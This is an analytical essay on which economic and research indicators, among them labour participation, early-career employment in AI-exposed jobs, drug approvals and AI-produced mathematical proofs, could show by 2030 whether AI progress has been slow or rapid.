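The survey's spread seems too wide for a world without rapid AI. The pooled forecast gives a 10% chance that participation will exceed 65.2% in 2030. That would require a rise of 2.6 points in five years, more than in any five-year period since 1980, while the population is ageing. AI displacement can't explain why economists thought such a large rise was this likely. About 85% of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario, rather than from disagreement among them.

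As with GDP growth, though, the historical spread may be too narrow if progress is rapid, so the mixed column is probably the most sensible of the three. On those assumptions, participation has to fall to about 58.3% to make rapid progress as likely as not, and the chance of such a fall if progress is rapid is about 40%. The equivalent chance for GDP growth was only about 11%. Participation could therefore be the better indicator, provided other causes of a fall can be ruled out.

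### Ageing, immigration, schooling and recessions

Ageing is the most predictable of these reasons. About 84% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What’s Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?*. If 1% of adults moved from the younger group to the older one, overall participation would fall by 0.65 percentage points, even if participation within each age group stayed the same.

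Forecasters disagree about how large the demographic effect will be. Karger and colleagues note that the Congressional Budget Office expects participation to average 62.4% from 2025 to 2029 and still be 62.1% in the late 2040s. The economists they surveyed expect 61.5% in 2030 and 59.2% in 2050, even with slow AI progress. These economists may think that slow progress would still push some people out of work, or they may have extended the decline of the past two decades.

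The estimated effect of AI depends on the choice of baseline. A participation rate of 61.5% in 2030 would be about what the economists expect under slow AI progress, but someone using the Congressional Budget Office's figures might see almost a percentage point of unexplained job loss. The baseline also affects the estimate by Karger and colleagues that rapid AI progress would mean about ten million fewer jobs by 2050. They attribute only the difference between the slow and rapid forecasts to AI, so their estimate of the total effect is too low if AI also causes some of the decline in the slow scenario.

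One way to remove the effect of ageing is to hold the age mix fixed:

adjusted participation = sum over age groups of (share of adults in a base year × participation today)

It is simpler to look only at prime-age participation, which leaves out most students and retired people and should also show a larger effect. The labour force is six million people smaller in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Prime-age participation would be about 3 points lower in the rapid scenario if that difference were spread evenly across the labour force, and nearly 5 points lower if all six million were of prime age.

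The survey had no question about prime-age participation, so it is unclear which of these the economists had in mind. The prime-age measure would also miss a 60-year-old who retires after losing her job to AI. It still falls in recessions, too. After the 2008 financial crisis it dropped by about two percentage points and took roughly a decade to recover, so a deep recession in 2028 could look much like displacement by AI.

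Immigration has little direct effect on the US participation rate. In October 2026, participation was 66.5% among people born abroad and 61.0% among those born in the United States. If two million fewer foreign-born adults lived in the country, the overall rate would be only about 0.03 percentage points lower. Immigration affects job growth much more. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* reports that the economy needed more than 150,000 new jobs a month in 2024 to keep up with the working-age population, but only between zero and 40,000 in late 2026, because of retirements and restrictions on immigration. The weak job growth of 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that AI is replacing workers.

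Teenagers can affect the total noticeably, although they make up only about 6% of adults in these statistics. Their participation rose from 34.9% in July 2026 to 36.7% in October, which accounted for nearly a fifth of the growth in the labour force over those months. Prime-age figures avoid this noise. However, if AI made first jobs scarce and young people stayed in college longer as a result, prime-age figures would miss that too, at least for the first few years. (The next section covers young workers in exposed occupations.)

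### The fall in 2026

Labour force participation was 62.5% in November 2025, according to Fox Business' *US added 64K jobs in November after losing 105K in October*. It fell to 61.5% by June 2026, the lowest since 1976 outside the pandemic, and to 61.4% in July. A straight line from the January 2025 rate to the economists' forecast for rapid AI progress would have reached 61.6% that July, so participation was already below that line.

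But a large part of this fall came from new population estimates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys about 60,000 households a month and scales up their answers using estimates of the population. In January 2026 it switched to new estimates, which had fewer men aged 25 to 54 and more women aged 65 and over. The switch lowered measured participation by 0.4 percentage points and left the unemployment rate unchanged, according to the BLS. The new estimates correct the population figures back to 2020, but the BLS put the whole correction into a single month.

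The economists made their forecasts before the BLS published the new figures in March, so recent readings must be raised by about 0.4 points to be comparable with the forecasts. November's 61.8% then becomes 62.2%, which is 0.4 points lower than in January 2025. This decline almost exactly matches a straight line to the slow scenario's forecast, which would also have fallen by 0.4 points over that period. A straight line to the rapid scenario's forecast would have fallen by 1.2 points. In the table of probabilities above, a reading of 59.0% likewise corresponds to a published figure of about 58.6%.

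The change in population estimates also explains why the labour force seems to have shrunk by a million people over the year to November, as Rainey reports. The new estimates removed 1.4 million people from the labour force at once. Without that change, it would have grown by about 0.4 million. If the labour force was growing slightly, a smaller labour force can't be the main reason unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% over the same year, although The Straits Times gives that explanation.

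Even the remaining fall of 0.4 points might be partly noise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considers a twelve-month change in the labour force statistically significant only if it exceeds about 1.1 million people, or about 0.4 points of participation. Over two months, the threshold is about 0.3 points. Sampling error will matter much less by 2030, because it is small compared with a gap of 2.2 points, but it makes any single month in 2026 a poor guide. Between July and October, participation rose by half a point.

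There is little sign that AI caused the fall in participation. People who leave the workforce because AI took their jobs would often still want to work, but the BLS count of people outside the labour force who want a job was 6.0 million in both June and October. Applications for unemployment benefits were at their lowest in more than 57 years in late November, and there were slightly more job openings than unemployed people. Retirement is a simpler explanation. But the lack of clear displacement so far is only weak evidence against rapid AI progress by 2030, since most of the displacement in that scenario would come later.

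### Unemployment and the labour share

The unemployment rate is unlikely to distinguish the scenarios. Economists expect it to be only one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, and even a mild recession can raise it by more than that. Their pooled forecast has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and knowing the scenario would reduce that very little. The forecasts for people aged 20 to 24 are two points apart, but the monthly figures for this group are noisy. Their unemployment rate rose from 7.1% in August 2026 to 8.0% in September, then fell to 7.5% in October.

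Some people in the AI industry expect much more dramatic changes. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. A rise that large would be obvious even without statistics. There was no sign of it yet in November 2026, when unemployment was 4.0%, but most of the five years remained.

The labour share is the only indicator in the first table that looks closer to the rapid scenario than to the slow one. At 53.0%, it is already a percentage point below the forecast for moderate progress in 2030. The comparison is rough, because official statistics include several versions of the labour share that can differ by a few points.

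The labour share was also falling long before generative AI. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, workers' share of business income fell by about two percentage points every five years between 2000 and 2023, which is two thirds of the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts. In the year to November 2026, hourly wages rose 3.0% while prices rose about 3.7%. If prices keep rising faster than wages, the labour share could reach the rapid scenario's 52% by 2030 even if AI progress is slow.

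## Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI

National employment totals can hide a large change in a small group. If AI takes over much of the routine work that firms give to new programmers and customer service agents, employers might hire fewer beginners but keep everyone else. The participation and unemployment rates would hardly move. Payroll records list each worker's age, job and pay every month, so they could show the change years earlier.

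Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that US employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had not kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. By June 2026, it was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace. Economists dispute whether AI caused this gap. Even if it did, the gap might look much the same with slow AI progress as with rapid progress.

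### How researchers score exposure

The payroll study relies mainly on scores that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024) published in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. For each task, human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. An occupation's score is roughly

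β = share of tasks a chatbot could speed up this much + ½ × share that would also need extra software

If a chatbot could halve the time a bookkeeper spends on four of ten tasks, and could do the same for four more only with extra software, the job's exposure score would be 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, because tasks that need extra software count half. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) gives average scores of 0.04 for dishwashers and 0.74 for one group of social scientists.

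A high exposure score doesn't mean that AI will replace anyone, since demand may grow as the work gets cheaper. The scores also don't measure whether anybody uses AI for the work, and they reflect what language models could do in 2023.

### What the payroll records show

ADP, a payroll company, serves US firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any time. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

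Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The gap is therefore

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

About half of the employment gap among young workers comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10%.

Firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs did not leave faster than before. The declines in young workers' employment were largest in occupations where people ask Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them rather than help them with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what beginners have, more easily than knowledge from experience.

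Changes in how the study calculates its headline figure exaggerate the trend. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) raised it to 16% that November. Both figures adjusted for shocks that hit a whole firm at once. The 19% figure comes from a simpler comparison without that adjustment. The same comparison gave 15% for July 2025, so the gap widened by four percentage points in the next eleven months, not by the six points between 13% and 19%. The adjusted estimates have also been more sensitive to how the team processes the data.

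The 2026 version reports "no evidence of widespread, economy-wide job displacement". Total employment at the firms in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

These findings are compatible because young workers in exposed jobs make up less than 6% of the sample. If their employment had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment would be at most 1.2% higher, or about a third of a percentage point a year since 2022. Ordinary fluctuations in national data could easily hide a difference that small. If AI caused the gap, its effects appear in payroll records well before they appear in national totals.

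### How far the result extends beyond ADP's clients

The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked it against the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell behind that in the least exposed group by 13 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in the survey, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

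The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers' employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in others. Offices may have hired fewer beginners while schools, hospitals and government agencies hired more. Part of the difference could also come from changes to the survey's population weights in 2024. A Census Bureau study by Tucker found a similar pattern by age and industry in government employment records. The direction of the result therefore seems sound, but the evidence doesn't justify applying the 19% to the whole economy.

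### Danish firms that use AI did not cut more

If AI is replacing beginners, the firms that use it should have cut their hiring of beginners most. ADP's data can't show whether they did, because the firms are anonymous, but Danish data can. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a late 2024 survey, conducted with help from Statistics Denmark, of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and customer support. The paper links their answers to official records of jobs and pay, then compares workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

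Denmark had a similar decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce employment or hiring more than others, even for early-career workers. Effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects larger than 2%.

This is the best evidence against the AI explanation, but it has gaps. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them at work, so the comparison group was using AI too. A firm might also stop hiring beginners because it expects AI to do their work later. A firm that uses AI well could take customers from its rivals, in which case it would keep its beginners and the rivals would hire fewer. The records also end in December 2024, when few firms had AI systems that could finish long tasks by themselves.

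Brynjolfsson and colleagues have weaker evidence in the other direction. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the US states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it least. But states differ in many other ways, including how many technology companies they have.

### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and remote work

The timing gives a reason to look for causes other than AI. Torsten Slok of Apollo told Fortune (2026) that unemployment among recent graduates began to diverge from the general rate around April 2022, months before ChatGPT. Harvard economist David Deming writes in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026) that the share of new hires going to junior workers in four countries was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since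 allowed that AI's effects may have begun as late as 2024, according to Good Morning America. If so, something else caused the earlier part of the gap.

Higher interest rates are another possible explanation for young workers' losses in jobs exposed to AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and beginners suffer most when firms stop adding staff. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed and pointed to rates. If they are right, young workers should have lost the most ground in jobs that are sensitive to interest rates, and the gap should have narrowed as rates came down. Neither happened in the payroll data. Rate-sensitive jobs, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and the gap kept widening while rates stabilised and then fell. However, the measure of rate sensitivity comes from data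 before 2020 and may capture goods industries better than offices.

Another possibility is that firms hired too many office workers during the pandemic and then corrected the mistake. If so, the decline should have stopped once employment in exposed jobs returned to its earlier level relative to other jobs. It rose 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, lost that gain by November 2022, and then fell about 17 points further. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations barely changes the result, so a correction in technology hiring can't explain much of the decline.

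Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation for the fall in early-career hiring. New employees learn by watching experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home has less reason to hire beginners. Most jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. By 2025, the early-career share of hires was 8% to 11% below its 2019 level in all four countries (University of Warwick, *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*). Once the paper accounted for remote work, the link between AI exposure and early-career hiring became much weaker.

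OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the New York Fed found US companies less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Temple University economist Joshua Mask (2026) found lower pay for new workers in remote-friendly occupations but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

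When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's method on the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a decline in young people's share of hires. The difference may come from the data, because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and judged seniority by job role instead of age. Jobs that people can't do from home offer a cleaner test. Young workers' employment also grew more slowly in the jobs of this kind with high AI exposure, such as bank teller, receptionist and filing clerk, and remote work can't easily explain that.

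The next table shows the gap between the most and least exposed groups for ages 22 to 25 after adjusting for each rival cause. An estimate counts as clearly different from zero if it is at least about twice the size of its standard error, which measures its uncertainty.

| Adjusting for | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
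| Working from home | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Education is the most important factor in interpreting the employment gap. Something unrelated to AI, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates' prospects. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's real effect. These explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed group has a workforce with more than 35% graduates. AI could therefore account for most of the gap or very little of it, although the role of automation and the result for on-site jobs make the latter less likely.

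### Why broader studies find less

Several other studies mostly measure something different from the payroll study, so they conflict with it less than they seem to. Karger and colleagues report that Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab found the share of US workers at each level of AI exposure broadly stable. A shift of about 1% of employment over more than three years would barely change those shares, so the finding is evidence against mass displacement, which the payroll study didn't find either.

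Davis (2026), at the Dallas Fed, found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022 but that wages there had not fallen. Average pay can rise even when employers want fewer workers, because firms may hire fewer beginners, who earn less. An office with eight senior employees on $100,000 and two juniors on $50,000 pays $90,000 on average. If one junior leaves and the office doesn't replace her, the average rises to about $94,400 without anyone getting a raise.

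Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided this problem by looking separately at people who stayed in their jobs and at new hires. Among people of all ages who stayed in their jobs, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Young people's starting pay showed no clear link with exposure. The data cover only base pay, so they would miss a cut in bonuses or shares.

The most recent test, by Fairlie and Wu (2026) in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, uses data from the summer of 2026. New graduates look for jobs in those months, and Fairlie and Wu reasoned that AI use at work might by then be widespread enough to affect them. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise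 significantly compared with either group. Counting people who want a job but aren't looking adds almost two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

This result is reassuring about unemployment but is weaker evidence about which jobs graduates get. A trained programmer who now works at a hotel counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data but is missing from the exposed occupations in ADP's records. The growth in less exposed jobs for young people suggests that some have made such a switch. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute also doubts that AI is to blame, because unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees. That points to a weak job market in general, but general weakness can't explain why exposed jobs did worse than others for people of the same age.

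### Would the gap differ between the scenarios?

None of these studies examines how the gap would depend on future AI progress, so the predictions below are inferences from the scenario descriptions and the payroll results.

The size of the employment gap among 22-to-25-year-olds is probably a poor guide to the speed of AI progress. If AI caused the gap, the systems of 2022 to 2026 were capable enough to do so, and even the slow scenario includes AI that does half of all day-long freelance coding jobs. A firm that can automate a beginner's tasks has reason to hire fewer beginners, whether or not AI can also do a senior engineer's work. If a 19% gap by mid-2026 were 1.5 times as likely under rapid progress as otherwise, it would raise the economists' 14% probability of the rapid scenario only to 20%.

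A larger gap in 2028 could also be mistaken for a sign of rapid AI progress. Even if the gap widens no faster than it has recently, it will reach about 28% by mid-2028. The age bracket also turns over completely every four years, so if firms cut their hiring of beginners once, in early 2023, and then held it steady, the gap would grow until about 2027 and level off. Further widening in 2028 would suggest that firms were still cutting beginner hiring, but wider adoption of AI could cause that even if the technology had hardly improved.

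The decline would be more informative if it spread to workers well past the start of their careers. People who failed to get an exposed job at 23 in 2023 will be 28 in 2028, so a gap will probably appear among workers in their late twenties even if AI stops improving. That gap may already be appearing, since employment of 26-to-30-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was about 5 points behind, with a standard error of 3. But people who missed out as beginners will still be too young in 2028 to cause a decline at ages 35 to 49. The standard errors for those ages are also about 3 points, so a relative fall of 6 points or more would stand out.

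Pay is a less certain sign than employment, because employers rarely cut wages and the effect of automation on pay depends on which tasks it removes. If AI does the easy parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise and may pay better, even if fewer people do it. If AI does the expert parts, pay may fall.

Rapid progress could also make this measure less reliable. The exposure scores come from 2023, and more capable AI would affect jobs that had low scores then. Suppose employment of young workers ends up 25% below its 2022 level in the exposed jobs and 10% below in the others. The gap would be 1 − 0.75/0.90, or 17%, which is smaller than in 2026 even though far more people would be affected. The economist Jed Kolko told Good Morning America that such studies have limited predictive value because the jobs at risk change as the technology does.

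Researchers could deal with this by rescoring occupations' exposure to AI each year. If AI first became able to do a particular kind of accounting in 2027, employment in that field should start to fall behind only after 2027. Interest rates and remote work would be unlikely to produce the same sequence across many occupations, so yearly scores would also help establish whether AI was the cause.

| By mid-2028 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
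|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed workers aged 22–25 | Gap of 20–30%, levelling off | Gap of 25–35%, still widening | Large losses, but the gap may shrink as other jobs suffer |
| Exposed workers aged 35–49 | Little or no gap | Small gap in routine office work | Clear gap, with layoffs as well as less hiring |
| Pay in exposed jobs | Little change | Slower growth for new hires | Falling for many, including existing staff |
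| Jobs with lower scores in 2023 | Little change | Declines in some office jobs | Declines in most office jobs, and in manual jobs if robots keep up |

Slow adoption could make employment in 2028 look like the slow column even if AI progress is rapid, and wide adoption could make it look like the rapid column even if progress is slow. A decline among experienced workers would still be evidence of rapid progress, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the chance that exposed workers aged 35 to 49 fall at least 10% behind by mid-2028 is 3% in the slow scenario, 10% in the moderate one and 30% in the rapid one. These are guesses, because no survey has collected such estimates. A decline that large would lower the economists' probability of slow progress from 39% to about 11%, raise that of rapid progress from 14% to 42%, and leave that of moderate progress at 47%. On the same guesses, there is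 a 90% chance that the decline won't happen, in which case the probability of rapid progress would fall only to 11%.

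## Research output in science and in AI development

National statistics and payroll records change only after employers adopt AI. Changes in research appear earlier, and the scenarios differ sharply there. In the rapid scenario described by Karger and colleagues, AI researchers finish years of work in months or even days. In the slow scenario, AI can review the literature, but breakthroughs still come from laboratories run by people.

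The most direct test would be to time research projects of similar difficulty, from posing a question to reaching an answer that other researchers accept, and see whether they get shorter. No statistical agency does this. Projects rarely have a clear start, and nobody knows how hard a problem is until someone has solved it. The usual substitutes are counts of papers, patents, new drugs and solved problems.

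### Papers and patents

Papers often appear within days of completion, but AI speeds up the writing as well as the research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, searched about two million preprints for traces of AI-assisted writing. Researchers who seemed to have started using a language model posted about a third more papers on the main server for physics, mathematics and computing, and over 50% more on servers for biology and the social sciences. The data end in mid-2024, when models could polish a draft but do little research alone. If half of all researchers posted 40% more papers because they wrote faster, the total number of papers would rise by 20% without any research having gone faster.

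Counting AI use has a similar weakness. According to OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026), about 1.3 million people a week discuss advanced science or mathematics with ChatGPT, sending 8.4 million messages, an average of six or seven each. These counts don't show whether ChatGPT helped with a new proof or a bibliography.

A patent application must claim something new and useful. But the US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so an invention filed in July 2028 becomes public in January 2030. AI also makes applications easier to write, and companies can keep inventions secret. A surge in patents before 2030 would therefore mostly reflect work from 2028 or earlier, and an unknown part of it would come from easier drafting rather than more invention.

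### New drugs

Drug approvals are a better measure of useful research, but they come very late. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, concludes that the drugs approved by 2030 will be ones that were already in development when the report was written. AI may be helping to develop new drugs by then, but under current rules those drugs are unlikely to have reached the market.

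The annual count of new drug approvals is also noisy. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 37 new drugs in 2022 and 55 in 2023, though drug development did not change radically between those years. An increase from 50 to 60 would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

The number of compounds entering human trials would respond sooner than drug approvals, perhaps within a year or two of better AI design tools. But roughly nine in ten such compounds fail. If AI doubled the number of candidates but halved each one's chance of working, the number of new drugs would stay the same, and it would take years to find this out. Biology could therefore be in a research boom in 2029 with little increase in approvals.

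### Solved problems in mathematics

Mathematicians don't need to recruit patients or build prototypes, so AI can affect their output much sooner. In a report, Epoch AI gave this as a reason to expect especially large benefits in mathematics and software. The same report listed proving a substantial new theorem without help as a task at which AI had shown little improvement, but AI improved at it soon afterwards.

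In May 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. Then, on 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, all from a model it had not released. These are the largest claims since September, with the state of checking in late November:

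| Date | Claim | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI: a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion | Outside researchers found that the computer-checked proof differs from the written one, but think it is probably valid |
| 6 October | OpenAI: 722 manuscripts | Computer-checkable proofs for about 42% of the main results; 3 manuscripts withdrawn and 14 revised soon after release |
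| 26 October | OpenAI: the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit on how fast algorithms can be, is false | Outside experts are studying it but do not certify it |
| 26 October | OpenAI: Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound | Five outside physicists are satisfied, but do not fully understand the proof |
| 20 November | An Anthropic mathematician, with Claude: the Riemann Hypothesis, about prime numbers, is true | Several checking programs accept the proof |
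| 23 November | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately: VP ≠ VNP, about which formulas are hard to compute | Three checking programs accept Anthropic's proof; no full human review is on record |

Most of the checking relies on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The 42% comes from OpenAI's repository, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but worries that some of the proofs without a Lean version may contain serious errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one sign error led OpenAI to withdraw all three manuscripts, because two depended on the third.

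A successful Lean check confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the original problem. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, no outsider had yet reported making this comparison for the Riemann proof by 25 November, although the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98% or 99% sure that the proof was correct.

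A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code still proves the result, but by a different route. For Yang–Mills, the outside physicists checked that the code matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. But OpenAI had not shared the 1,147-page written version, and the result covers only half of the official problem.

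The experts studying the Exponential Time Hypothesis result include two people who proposed the hypothesis. They wrote in an open letter that taking part did not mean certifying the result, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports the state of checking for VP ≠ VNP.

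### Why the number of solved problems can mislead

Even if every proof holds, the number of solved problems depends heavily on who chooses them. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The 372 groups of results come to about 9% of the problems. That share would be a useful measure if OpenAI repeated the exercise with the same problems each year, but Sutherland complains that OpenAI has not published the problems the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with some of the questions, which would allow it to produce any number of answers.

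A list of problems fixed in advance avoids this, but people can still misread it. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, pointed out that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

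Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from August 2026 used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that no one had made progress on the main result for the problems in at least a decade, but later corrected this claim.

Claims about speed are open to the same doubt. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the allegation is true, the 88 hours leave out much of the work, and the result is weaker evidence that AI can compress years of research into days.

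The Yang–Mills proof builds on work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban. The physicist Edward Witten said that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. That suggests the proof needed a lot of skilled labour more than a new idea, and AI can now supply such labour quickly. Witten knows of no similar starting point for the unsolved half of the problem and guesses that a solution is far off.

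People may also have been close to some of these results without AI. Hours after Alpöge, who now works at Anthropic, announced the Riemann proof, another mathematician released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians were still working through the draft. If it is correct, AI didn't bring the result forward by much.

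It also matters what other researchers can do with the results. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A theorem that nobody understands can still be applied, but mathematicians learn little from it about how to solve the next problem. One could count how often later work uses AI's results, though this would take years.

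### What the mathematics says about the scenarios

These caveats limit what anyone can infer from a count, but they don't explain away what happened in 2026. In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves a hard problem in a new way. Unless many of the proofs turn out to be wrong, AI had already exceeded that in mathematics by November 2026, four years before the scenario's date.

However, the scenarios cover research in general, and mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check millions of attempted steps and reject the bad ones, which helps a model learn and avoid mistakes. Cancer biologists have no comparable way to check their work. AI could therefore transform mathematics even in the moderate scenario. If the results of 2026 were three times as likely under the rapid scenario as otherwise, they would raise the economists' 14% probability of that scenario to 33%. The factor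 of three is a guess, but the economists answered before any of these results appeared, so some increase seems reasonable.

Economic statistics won't reflect this for a while. The Riemann Hypothesis has almost no direct commercial use, and mathematicians already assumed it was true. Some of the other results could matter more. On 24 November OpenAI published a method for multiplying large grids of numbers, the operation that takes up most of the computing in AI. Doubling the width of the grids multiplies the work by eight with the method taught in school, but only by about 4.8 with the new method, if the proof is right. These figures describe what happens as the grids grow without limit, so the new method could still be slower at any size people use. Root.cz notes that its practical value will depend on how well programmers can make it run on real hardware.

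### Research productivity and the delay before growth

Economists have a standard way to relate research to growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define

research productivity = growth in total factor productivity ÷ effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average wage of skilled workers. On this measure, US research productivity has fallen by about 5% a year since the 1930s, halving roughly every 13 years. The US economy has kept growing by employing far more researchers.

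Rapid AI progress would probably lower measured research productivity at first. This measure is the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP) divided by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. Suppose a country spends $100 billion on research, a skilled worker earns $100,000, and TFP grows by 1% a year. The country has one million effective researchers. If it spends another $100 billion in 2028 on AI systems that do research, that number doubles to two million. Until businesses use the new discoveries, TFP still grows by 1%, so measured research productivity halves. An economist who looked only at this ratio would conclude that ideas had suddenly become much harder to find.

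Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, estimated that academic research takes about 20 years to affect productivity in industry. A company's own research affects its productivity sooner, because the company chose the problem and can use the answer. AI might shorten the delay by helping engineers turn discoveries into products, but factories would still have to replace equipment and customers would have to switch to the new products.

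Even a much shorter delay would hide a research boom before 2030. Suppose research everywhere doubles in speed at the start of 2028, and this eventually raises TFP growth from 1% to 2% a year. Suppose also that the increase arrives evenly over ten years. Growth would then be 0.05 percentage points higher on average in 2028 and 0.15 points higher in 2029. Spread over the five years from 2025 to 2029, that adds

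(0.05 + 0.15) ÷ 5 = 0.04 percentage points a year

This is about a twentieth of the 0.8-point gap between the economists' TFP forecast for the rapid scenario and their unconditional forecast. If research became ten times as fast, and growth eventually rose tenfold as well, the same calculation would give 0.36 points. Even an acceleration that large couldn't be distinguished from an ordinary spell of good growth using the productivity data available in early 2030.

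### How AI companies measure their own progress

The delay is shortest when AI companies use AI to improve AI. The product is software, the company is its first user, and a better training method can go into the next model within months. Faster AI research would also help bring about the rapid scenario, whereas most economic indicators only reflect it afterwards.

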